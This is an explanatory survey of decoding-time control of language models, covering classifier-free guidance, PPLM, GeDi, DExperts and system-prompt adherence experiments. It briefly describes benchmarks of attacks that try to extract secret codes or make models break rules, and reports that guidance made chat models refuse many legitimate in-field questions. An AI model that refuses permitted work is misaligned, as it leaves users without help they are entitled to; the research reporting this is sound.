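# Guided sampling and decoding-time control of language models as an alternative to fine-tuning

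## How language models choose words, and where guidance comes from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers who want different behaviour usually train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Decoding-time control leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes how the next word is chosen. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), also separates training-stage methods from inference-stage methods, and includes prompting and edits to a network's internal states in the second group. The frozen model being controlled is called the reference model, written π_ref.

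The best-known technique of this kind, classifier-free guidance, comes from image generators. To understand how it works on text, the reader needs to know what a language model computes before it produces a word.

### From text to a sampled token

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or a part of one. One forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the text so far, yields a raw score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

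p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it.

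Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| good | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| cold | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it out. Dividing the logits by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, a fact that also matters for guidance. Other common settings cut the list of candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. All of these settings affect how varied the text is, but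 none specifies the topic, tone or quality a user wants.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples to put that information into the weights. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those responses. The model learns to imitate these responses, but the examples contain no comparison between a good response and a slightly better one.

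In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model. This network takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number, which is higher for the kind of response people preferred. The language model then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely, and limits how far one update can move the probabilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 first on examples and then by reinforcement learning on human rankings. Human evaluators preferred the output of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to that of the original GPT-3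 with 175 billion.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree everywhere, and it grows as p puts more weight where q puts little. In the soup example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 between the new and old distributions. A later section gives the full training objective, which uses this divergence as a penalty.

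Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same balance between preference and drift, but needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. For each pair of responses in a fixed dataset, it adjusts the weights to make the preferred response more likely compared with the rejected one, measuring each probability relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

PPO and DPO both produce a new set of weights, and a new goal generally requires another training run. Yang and Klein (2021) add in *FUDGE*, a paper on steering text without retraining, that a model fine-tuned on formal writing, for example, also learns the dataset's other peculiarities, and it is hard to keep the formality without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

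### Classifier guidance

The problem of control also arose in image generation, in a different form. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each of many steps. At every step the network predicts the noise in the current image, and subtracting some of that noise moves the image in the direction that increases its log-probability, log p(x), fastest.

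Diffusion models covered the variety of real images well, but their pictures looked worse than those of generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time. Those networks could produce better images by giving up some variety, and nobody had a good way to do the same with diffusion models. Lowering the temperature does this for text, but the obvious equivalents for diffusion models gave blurry images.

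In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used a classifier to trade diversity for fidelity. They trained it on images at every level of noise to estimate p(c|x), the probability that a partly denoised image x belongs to class c. During sampling, they computed the gradient of log p(c|x) with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the estimated probability of c. They multiplied this gradient by a scale factor and used the result to shift each denoising step.

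Bayes' rule explains why this steers the model to the right place. The distribution of images of class c is proportional to p(x) p(c|x), so its log-gradient is the sum of the diffusion model's own gradient and the classifier's. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by γ gives

p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^γ

At γ = 1, this is ordinary conditional sampling. Raising γ above 1 acts like lowering the temperature, but only on the part of the distribution that concerns the condition. Suppose two images are equally probable under p(x), and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The first image is 1.5 times as likely to be sampled at γ = 1, about 3.4 times as likely at γ = 3, and about 58 times as likely at γ = 10.

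A scale of 1 was not enough for a diffusion model with no knowledge of classes. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they didn't look like that class to a person. Raising the scale brought the probability close to 100%. When Dhariwal and Nichol applied guidance to a model that already took the class as an input, precision, the share of generated images that pass for real ones, rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.82 at a scale of 1 and 0.88 at a scale of 10. But recall, the share of real images that the generated set covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32 at the same scales.

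### Removing the classifier

Off-the-shelf classifiers fail on noisy images, so each diffusion model needed its own classifier. The measured improvement in image quality might also have been partly an artefact, because the standard measures of quality rely on classifiers, and classifier guidance works similarly to a method for fooling them, in which researchers nudge an image's pixels along the classifier's gradient.

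At a workshop in 2021, Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier by applying Bayes' rule in the other direction. Since p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c) / p(x),

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)

Both terms on the right come from a diffusion model, one with the condition as input and one without it. Putting the difference in place of the classifier's gradient gives the rule for classifier-free guidance (CFG):

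guided prediction = unconditional + γ × (conditional − unconditional)

If the prediction for some pixel is 0.2 without the condition and 0.5 with it, then γ = 1 returns 0.5 and γ = 3 returns 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The result lies well beyond the conditional prediction, in the direction in which the condition was already pulling. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight w that counts from 0, so that γ = 1 + w.)

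One network can make both predictions if it is trained on both cases. Ho and Salimans removed the class label from a random 10% of training examples, so the network also learned to predict without one. They then used a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to generate 50,000 images at each of many guidance strengths. Their table lists two measures, FID and the Inception score. FID is a distance between the generated images and real ones, and it rises when either quality or variety drops. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence.

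| Guidance strength γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 260.2 |

A small amount of guidance improved both measures. With more guidance, each image became a clearer example of its class, but the set as a whole grew less varied, and some strongly guided images had oversaturated colours. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm in applications where some groups are already rare in the data.

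The derivation relies on Bayes' rule, which makes the difference between the two predictions the gradient of a classifier only if both predictions are exact. Two outputs of an unconstrained network need not correspond to any classifier, as Ho and Salimans say, and they present the method's success as an empirical finding. That success at least partly answers the suspicion about artefacts, because the scores rose without any classifier gradient in the procedure. The method requires a second forward pass of the full diffusion model at every step, whereas a classifier could have been smaller and faster.

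Dieleman (2022), a DeepMind researcher, suggests in the essay *Guidance* why the classifier-free form works better. An ordinary classifier can reach the right label from a few details and ignore most of the image, so its gradient may point in arbitrary directions, while a generative model has to account for the whole image. Within months of the workshop paper, OpenAI had used CFG in its text-to-image model GLIDE, and then in DALL·E 2, and Google used it in Imagen. In these systems the condition c is a written prompt instead of a class label, and a higher γ makes the pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less. Dieleman thought this tradeoff was usually worthwhile, since a user who wants variety can change the prompt. He also noted that the same subtraction would work on a language model's logits, which is the subject of the next section.

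### Plug and Play Language Models

Researchers had borrowed from image generation to guide text before diffusion guidance existed. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) adapted a 2017 method that attached a classifier to an image generator. Their method, PPLM, combined OpenAI's GPT-2 with a small attribute model that estimated p(a|x), the probability that text x has attribute a. The attribute model could be as simple as a list of words on a topic, or a single-layer classifier for positive and negative sentiment.

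A gradient can adjust an image directly because pixel values are continuous, but tokens are discrete, so the word "soup" can't be made slightly more positive. PPLM therefore applied the gradient to the network's hidden states, specifically the stored representations of earlier tokens that the model uses to predict the next one. For each new token, the procedure ran GPT-2 forward, computed how well the likely continuation matched the attribute, and ran backward through the network to find the change in the stored states that would improve the match. It repeated this 3 to 10 times, then ran forward once more and sampled a token from the new distribution. Without constraints, these updates soon produced gibberish that satisfied the classifier. To limit this, Dathathri and colleagues added a KL penalty towards the unmodified model and mixed the new distribution with the original one.

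Human annotators judged 11.1% of plain GPT-2's passages to be on the intended topic, against 46.9% with PPLM, while average fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. In the paper's early comparison with reinforcement learning, annotators judged that 84.4% of PPLM's passages achieved the intended positive sentiment, against 13.3% of those from a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned with rewards for positivity. The comparison favored PPLM, because it could generate several passages and keep the best, and because the fine-tuned model was an early one to whose text another language model assigned very low probability.

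Slow generation held PPLM back. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.116 seconds per token with PPLM on the largest GPT-2, against 0.060 for the model alone. At that rate, a 256-token passage takes over 13 minutes instead of about 15 seconds. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts, rather than the 10,000 used for the other methods, because it was so slow. PPLM also needs access to the network's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service do not provide.

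Both problems go away if the steering acts on the output probabilities. Bayes' rule applies to a single token as it does to an image:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next token)

The language model supplies the first factor, a smaller model can estimate the second, and no gradient has to pass through the large network. The idea predates PPLM, but it had worked poorly. When Dathathri and colleagues compared a simple form of reweighting with PPLM, reweighting put 35.7% of passages on topic and PPLM put 47.8%. Better estimates of the second factor improved the results. Krause and colleagues' method took 0.095 seconds per token, more than 30 times faster than PPLM, and gave slightly stronger control over sentiment. Yang and Klein's method needed only the large model's logits.

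## Classifier-free guidance for text

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of Dieleman's suggestion, made about a year earlier, to subtract one set of logits from another. A common complaint about language models is that they ignore parts of the prompt or drift away from it, and the paper tried to fix this with classifier-free guidance, which image generators already used. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024) presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

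### Deriving the rule

Let c be the prompt and w a whole response. The target has the same form as in classifier guidance, with the prompt in place of the image's class:

P_γ(w|c) ∝ P(w) × P(c|w)^γ

P(w) is the probability of the response when the model has not seen the prompt. P(c|w) is the probability that this particular prompt came first, given the response, so it is high for a response that would hardly fit any other prompt. As with images, Bayes' rule replaces the classifier with P(w|c) / P(w), which gives

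P_γ(w|c) ∝ P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1)

A language model can compute both of these probabilities, because each is a product over tokens. Sanchez and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. In logarithms, it becomes

guided log-probability = unprompted + γ × (prompted − unprompted)

and the softmax turns the results back into probabilities. Logits work just as well as log-probabilities here, because the two differ by an amount that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels it. At γ = 0 the prompt has no influence, and γ = 1 is ordinary sampling with the prompt. Rescaling at every token means that the finished responses do not exactly follow the target for whole responses, a problem that a later section takes up.

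Each new token requires two forward passes. Both read the response written so far, but only one reads the prompt.

Language models do not need the special training that Ho and Salimans gave their image model for classifier-free guidance. Developers train language models on passages of limited length, often cut from longer documents, so the training data already includes many texts that are missing their beginning, as a text is when its prompt is dropped.

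This argument is weaker for models that have since been trained to hold conversations, where an answer nearly always follows a question. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that language models are not trained to make unprompted predictions for use in guidance, so those predictions are unstable. In practice, the second pass is rarely empty. Sanchez and colleagues kept the last token of the prompt in it for their benchmark tests, and later researchers mostly used a different prompt.

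### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for a review of a Thai restaurant, and the response so far is "The soup was". To keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens can come next. The rule gives each token a score, which is easiest to read in this form:

score = prompted probability × (prompted / unprompted)^(γ−1)

Dividing each score by the total gives the guided probabilities.

| Next token | With the prompt | Without it | Guided, γ = 1.5 | Guided, γ = 3 |
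|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| spicy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| warm | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The prompt triples the probability of "spicy", from 0.1 to 0.3. At γ = 1.5 its score is 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52, against 0.46 for "good" and 0.16 for "warm", so "spicy" becomes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so it could not have moved "spicy" ahead of "good". A temperature of 0.5 would have raised the probability of "good" from 0.5 to 0.66.

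At γ = 3, the rule squares the ratio, which raises the probability of "spicy" to 86%, from the 30% the model assigned it given the prompt.

A fourth token, "Thailand", might have a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and 0.00001 without it. "The soup was Thailand" makes no sense, but the prompt makes the word 100 times as probable. At γ = 1.5 its guided probability is still below 1%, and at γ = 2 it is about 6%. At γ = 3 its score is 0.001 × 100² = 10, compared with 2.7 for "spicy", so the sampler would choose "Thailand" about 76% of the time. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of improbable tokens, and a small error in a tiny probability can produce a very large ratio.

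Later versions of the method therefore exclude tokens that are implausible under the prompted model. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep a token only if its prompted probability is at least α times that of the most probable token, with α set to 0.1. In the example, the cutoff would be 0.05, which removes "Thailand" and leaves the other three. They took this threshold from a method that subtracts a small model's predictions from a large model's, which the next section describes. They acknowledge that guidance with the threshold no longer follows from Bayes' rule, and they found only modest gains from adding it.

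The threshold also usefully prevents guidance from changing the output when the prompted model is nearly certain of the next token. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.095, so only that token remains.

Even with moderate prompts, text tolerates less guidance than images do. Strengths of 3 to 5 are common for images, but Sanchez and colleagues found that values below 2 worked best for most of their text prompts. They suggest the softmax is one reason, because a change in the largest logit shifts the probability of every other token.

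### Negative prompts

The unprompted prediction is the starting point that the rule moves away from, and any other prediction can take its place. A negative prompt supplies one:

guided log-probability = negative + γ × (prompted − negative)

At γ = 1 the negative prompt cancels out and has no effect, so it only works at higher strengths.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues illustrate negative prompting on the web page for *Stay On Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* with six short stories, which are too few to measure anything. They asked GPT-2 to continue a sentence about a dragon flying over Paris, at γ = 1.5. In the first three stories, the dragon killed at least 80 people, struck an American and attacked a wedding. They then sampled three more with the single word "killing" as the negative prompt. In these, firefighters were repairing a cathedral after a snowstorm, a second dragon landed in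 France, and somebody detained a man and a young girl for flying over the city.

A negative prompt gives more precise control when it differs from the main prompt in only one respect. Whatever the two prompts share affects both predictions similarly and largely cancels in the subtraction, so guidance mostly exaggerates the difference. Sanchez and colleagues used this for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message in a chatbot. Their negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction to write "an appropriate response", and their main prompt replaced that phrase with "a sad response". Both prompts also included the user's question, so the subtraction did not reduce its influence.

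The same idea can keep a model's output close to a source document. Sanchez and colleagues mention a method from the same year that runs the model once with the document and once without it, and this made summaries more faithful.

### The first tests

Sanchez and colleagues ran their main benchmarks on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families, the largest with 65 billion parameters. None of these models had the instruction tuning that chatbots now receive, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

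The most striking result came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Guidance at γ = 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. All 15 models improved. LAMBADA suits the method unusually well because people can guess the last word only from the whole passage. The second pass was given only the token before the missing word, so the subtraction penalised words that merely fit that token.

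Guidance lowered the accuracy of all 15 models on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Sanchez and colleagues could not explain the drop. The four LLaMA models also lost between 1.5 and 3.3 points on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. Increasing the question's influence on the output presumably helps little when the model hasn't learned the answer.

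Guidance needs two forward passes, so it takes about as much computation as running a model twice the size without guidance. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options on nine tasks and found no statistically significant difference on five. Guidance did better on LAMBADA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, while the larger model did better on WinoGrande and TriviaQA. They concluded that a model with guidance can generally match one twice as large. That conclusion is somewhat generous, since a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality, and the comparison used whichever guidance strength had worked best for each model.

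For code, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with automatic tests. The measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. CodeGen-350M, a small model trained on Python, gave these results at a temperature of 0.2:

| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
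| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

The best gain at pass@1, 0.8 points, is little more than one task out of 164. At pass@100 every guided setting did worse than ordinary sampling. On many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance, it never succeeded with guidance. The pattern was less regular at a temperature of 0.6, where weak guidance slightly raised pass@100 as well. Results for two larger CodeGen models, with 2 and 6 billion parameters, are hard to use. The first version of the paper gave the same figures for both, and the ICML version still does, in all 54 cells of the full tables, so at least one set must be wrong.

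Guidance showed a similar limit on reasoning tasks. Sanchez and colleagues had two chatbots of 30 and 65 billion parameters solve arithmetic problems by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Weak guidance helped the models finish with an answer in the required format, and accuracy rose. Above γ = 1.5, the answers remained well formatted, but the reasoning got worse and accuracy dropped.

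The results for system prompts were more encouraging. Sanchez and colleagues combined 25 system prompts with 46 user prompts and collected pairs of answers from the chatbot GPT4All-J, one without guidance and one with a guidance strength γ chosen at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers cast 611 blind votes comparing the answers. At γ = 3, 75% of votes favoured the guided answer for following the system prompt. For following the user's request, 52% favoured it, so guidance had not made the answers less relevant. If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received only about 100, which gives the 75% figure a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. That is small enough to show a clear preference for the guided answers, but too large to establish exactly which strength is best.

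Sanchez and colleagues also compared CFG with FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, in which a separate classifier steers the text. They used "That was a good movie!" as the prompt for positive sentiment and "Don't be mean" for avoiding toxicity. They measured how much each method increased the probability that a second classifier assigned to the desired label. CFG scored 0.312 for sentiment against 0.065 for FUDGE, and 0.523 against 0.045 for toxicity. They compare the move from classifier guidance to CFG with the move from PPO to DPO, since both remove a separate scoring model. But CFG needs a suitable prompt, and they concede that a classifier may do better where the goal is hard to express in words.

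### Less variety, and how guidance differs from instruction tuning

The losses at pass@100 follow from the loss of variety that image researchers had already seen, since a hundred attempts help only if they differ. Sanchez and colleagues measured this effect through entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. On nearly 33,000 prompts, guidance lowered the average entropy of Falcon-7B, an open model, from 5.4 to 4.7. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that guidance above 1 also improved quality and reduced diversity in diffusion language models, which a later section covers.

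Guidance lowers entropy and also reorders the tokens, as in the soup example, whereas lowering the temperature leaves their order unchanged. When Sanchez and colleagues had a model write about a dragon flying over Paris, guidance favoured tokens such as "dragons", "skyline" and "Cathedral", and suppressed "Queensland", "hostages" and "1913".

*Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* hypothesizes that guidance resembles instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions) because both make a model pay more attention to the prompt. It tests this by comparing the base Falcon-7B model under guidance with the instruction-tuned version. Guidance and tuning lowered entropy to a similar level, but the sets of tokens they favoured barely overlapped.

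A second comparison used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. It tested whether two models ranked the same texts as difficult, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The guided model's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the base model's and 0.70 with the instruction-tuned model's. Without guidance, the base model's correlation with the tuned model was 0.83, so by this measure guidance had moved the model away from its tuned version. Sanchez and colleagues concluded that guidance and instruction tuning might complement each other, so the natural next test was to apply guidance to instruction-tuned models.

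### System prompts in newer models

CFG never became as standard for text as for images. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as not widely adopted in the systems that run large language models. Researchers have still kept testing it, mainly on system prompts, where the original study had its clearest success in human evaluation.

Mu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They were interested in guardrails, by which they mean instructions that a response either obeys or breaks, such as an order to discuss only sales emails. The system prompts they collected for their experiments contained 5.1 of these on average. Their tests were:

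- **Handwritten:** 239 user messages, some in line with a realistic system prompt and some in conflict with it.
- **Distractors:** 504 conversations full of examples of an unrelated task, which may lead the model to forget its own.
- **S-RuLES:** simple games and security tasks in which the user tries to make the model break a rule.
- **TensorTrust:** attacks written by players of an online game, who tried to extract a secret code or get past it without knowing it.
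- **S-IFEval:** instructions about format or length that a program can check.

Mu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model, first on about 151,000 example conversations and then with DPO on about 30,000 preference pairs, which allows an unusually direct comparison of guidance with training. Most of the negative prompts left out the system prompt. For S-RuLES they also tried leaving out only the rules, so that test has two guided results. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

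| Test | Original model, γ = 1 | Original model, γ = 1.5 | Fine-tuned model, γ = 1 | Fine-tuned model, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| S-RuLES | 62.3 | 61.8 or 63.5 | 85.3 | 84.7 or 85.9 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| S-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Guidance alone produced about five-sixths of the improvement from fine-tuning on the distractors, and about half on S-IFEval. In both tests the system prompt and the user's request are compatible, and the model fails mainly because it loses track of its instructions. Guidance helped much less when the user was working against the system prompt, producing only about a fifth of the improvement from fine-tuning on TensorTrust and almost none on S-RuLES. The gains on the handwritten cases and TensorTrust are small enough to be due to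 chance.

After fine-tuning, guidance added about a point at most. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies a model's existing tendency to obey the system prompt. That would explain why guidance can help a model follow an instruction it was neglecting but can't teach it to handle a determined opponent. DPO also trains on rejected responses, so the fine-tuned model may already have learned much of what the negative prompt provides.

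They also tried another way to spend extra computation, which was to show the original model its own answer and ask it to correct any violation. This raised the score on the distractors from 61.9% to 69.8% but lowered it on S-RuLES from 54.9% to 50.5%. (These baselines come from a separate set of runs.)

A chatbot's training can also conflict with its system prompt. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model told to act as a six-year-old that still answers that iron melts at 1,538 degrees Celsius. They used a default system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", as the negative prompt so that guidance would push the model away from its usual manner. They tested five instruction-tuned models, always choosing the most probable token. They count guidance strength from 0, so their settings of 0, 1 and 2 appear here as γ = 1, 2 and 3.

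The table gives two of their measures. One is accuracy on format instructions under strict marking. The other, in the last three columns, is the percentage of questions in its field that the model was willing to answer when playing a specialist assistant, such as a medical one, that should answer those questions and refuse all others.

| Model | Format, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Answers in its field, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
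|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 53.3 | 36.5 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 90.4 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 |

All five models followed format instructions better at γ = 2, but most of the gain came from Llama. The average improvement in the table is 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives 5.2. At γ = 3, four of the five did worse than with no guidance. Llama also benefited most in Mu and colleagues' study, where it was the only ready-made chat model to receive guidance, so their results may be more favourable than is typical.

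Guidance had a more serious drawback in the specialist test. It did make the models refuse more questions outside their field, and Llama's refusal rate on these rose from 17.9% to 60.6% and then 80.7%. But in Dong and colleagues' own figures, every model also became less willing to answer legitimate questions at every step, which contradicts their claim that the models remained just as willing. At γ = 3, Llama refused more than half of the legitimate questions. The system prompt told it both to help and to refuse, and the contrast with a generally helpful assistant mainly amplified the refusing. A score that combines both kinds of question still improved for four of the five models, because they had refused so little to begin with.

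Guidance had its most dramatic effect when the models played a student who is bad at mathematics. With only an ordinary system prompt, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems in this role, but its accuracy fell to 31.5% at γ = 2 and 11% at γ = 3. Accuracy also fell when the same model played a good student, from 92.5% to 90% at γ = 2 and 75.5% at γ = 3. So at γ = 3, part of the bad student's drop in accuracy was probably due to damage to the model's reasoning.

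Other researchers have begun to combine the contrast with a trained component. *SyRuP* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and uses a learned reward to judge how well the text follows its system prompt, reinforced by a contrastive signal from the model itself. Unlike CFG, this method requires training a reward.

### Reasoning models

Long chains of thought are a harder test for guidance because one bad token can spoil everything after it. Yang and colleagues applied CFG to five recent models on tasks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, using "OUTPUT ERROR" as the negative prompt and a γ of 1.5. Guidance at every token helped DeepSeek-R1-7B, made little difference to three other models and harmed Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the five.

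They then found that wrong answers had higher entropy on average than correct ones, and that most of the difference came from a small number of very uncertain tokens. This led them to a selective version of CFG, which computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each step and applies guidance only if that entropy exceeds a threshold. The table shows average scores, with the selective version's threshold set to 0.5.

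| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance at uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

The selective version guided 15% to 33% of tokens and beat full guidance on every model. It raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 29.3% to 51.5%, but part of this gain probably came from breaking repetition. These runs always took the most probable token, which made that model repeat itself badly on these questions. Ordinary random sampling might also have broken the repetition.

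Yang and colleagues reran one test with random sampling, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1-7B improved from 54.2% to 62.9% with selective guidance, so repetition can't account for the whole effect. They also compared guidance at different kinds of token for Qwen3-8B, which scored 73.8% without guidance and 73.3% with guidance everywhere. Guiding only the tokens with entropy above 1.5 raised the score to 78.3%, while guiding only the rest lowered it to 71.7%. With eight attempts at each problem, that is about 11 more correct answers out of 240 than without guidance, and 5 fewer, respectively. These differences are small, but they fit Yang and colleagues' explanation that guidance does harm when it disturbs steps the model was already confident about.

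## Steering a large model with the difference between two others

Classifier-free guidance takes its contrast from one model run with two prompts, so it can only amplify what a prompt already brings out. Other methods take the contrast from two separate models and add it to a third. For every token in the vocabulary,

guided logit = base logit + s × (desired logit − undesired logit)

The base model is the reference model and is often large. The desired model has the behaviour a developer wants, and the undesired model lacks it or has the opposite behaviour. The strength s, which is written with different letters in different papers, sets how much of the difference to add. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies each token's base probability by (desired / undesired)^s and rescales the results to sum to 1. Classifier-free guidance is the case where all three models are the same model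 and only the desired run includes the prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a large model with no instruction tuning and a small model in two versions, one before instruction tuning and one after. All three models receive the text "What is the capital of Australia?" An untuned model may continue this as a list of quiz questions, so its next token could well be another "What". In this example, only three tokens are possible and s = 1.

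| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned / untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.04 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

Tuning the small model to answer questions made both cities 2.4 times as probable. It did not improve the model's knowledge of geography, and on its own the small tuned model would usually answer "Sydney". The combination answers "Canberra" 72% of the time because the large model gave Canberra three times the probability of Sydney, and multiplying both probabilities by the same ratio keeps them in that proportion. Raising s to 2 cuts the probability of "What" to about 0.1% but leaves Canberra three times as probable as Sydney.

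### Experts and anti-experts

Early methods of this kind controlled a single attribute, such as sentiment or toxicity. For GeDi, Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on text labelled with codes such as "positive" and "negative", so that it could predict the next token under either code. Bayes' rule then gives the probability, for each possible next token, that the text will belong to the desired class. If the classes are equally common and the text is r times as probable under the desired code as under the other, that probability is r / (1 + r). GeDi raises it to a power and multiplies the next-token probabilities of a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters by the result. GeDi needs two passes of the small model for each step, while an ordinary classifier would need tens of thousands of passes because it would have to read every candidate token separately.

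The comparison also cancels whatever the two classes have in common. A word like "cinematic" is likely in good and bad film reviews alike, so the ratio barely changes its probability. Krause and colleagues trained their small model on film reviews, and when they generated text from it directly, it tended to continue every prompt as a film review. When they used the same model as a guide, it could control the tone of passages that continued the openings of book chapters.

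DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, applies the general formula directly, using two separately tuned models in place of the two codes. To reduce toxicity, they tuned an expert on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had called toxic, and an anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic ones. They then steered GPT-2 Large, at s = 2, on 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations toxic, and the perplexity of the text under a larger model, where lower means more fluent.

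| Method | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| The expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained further on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |
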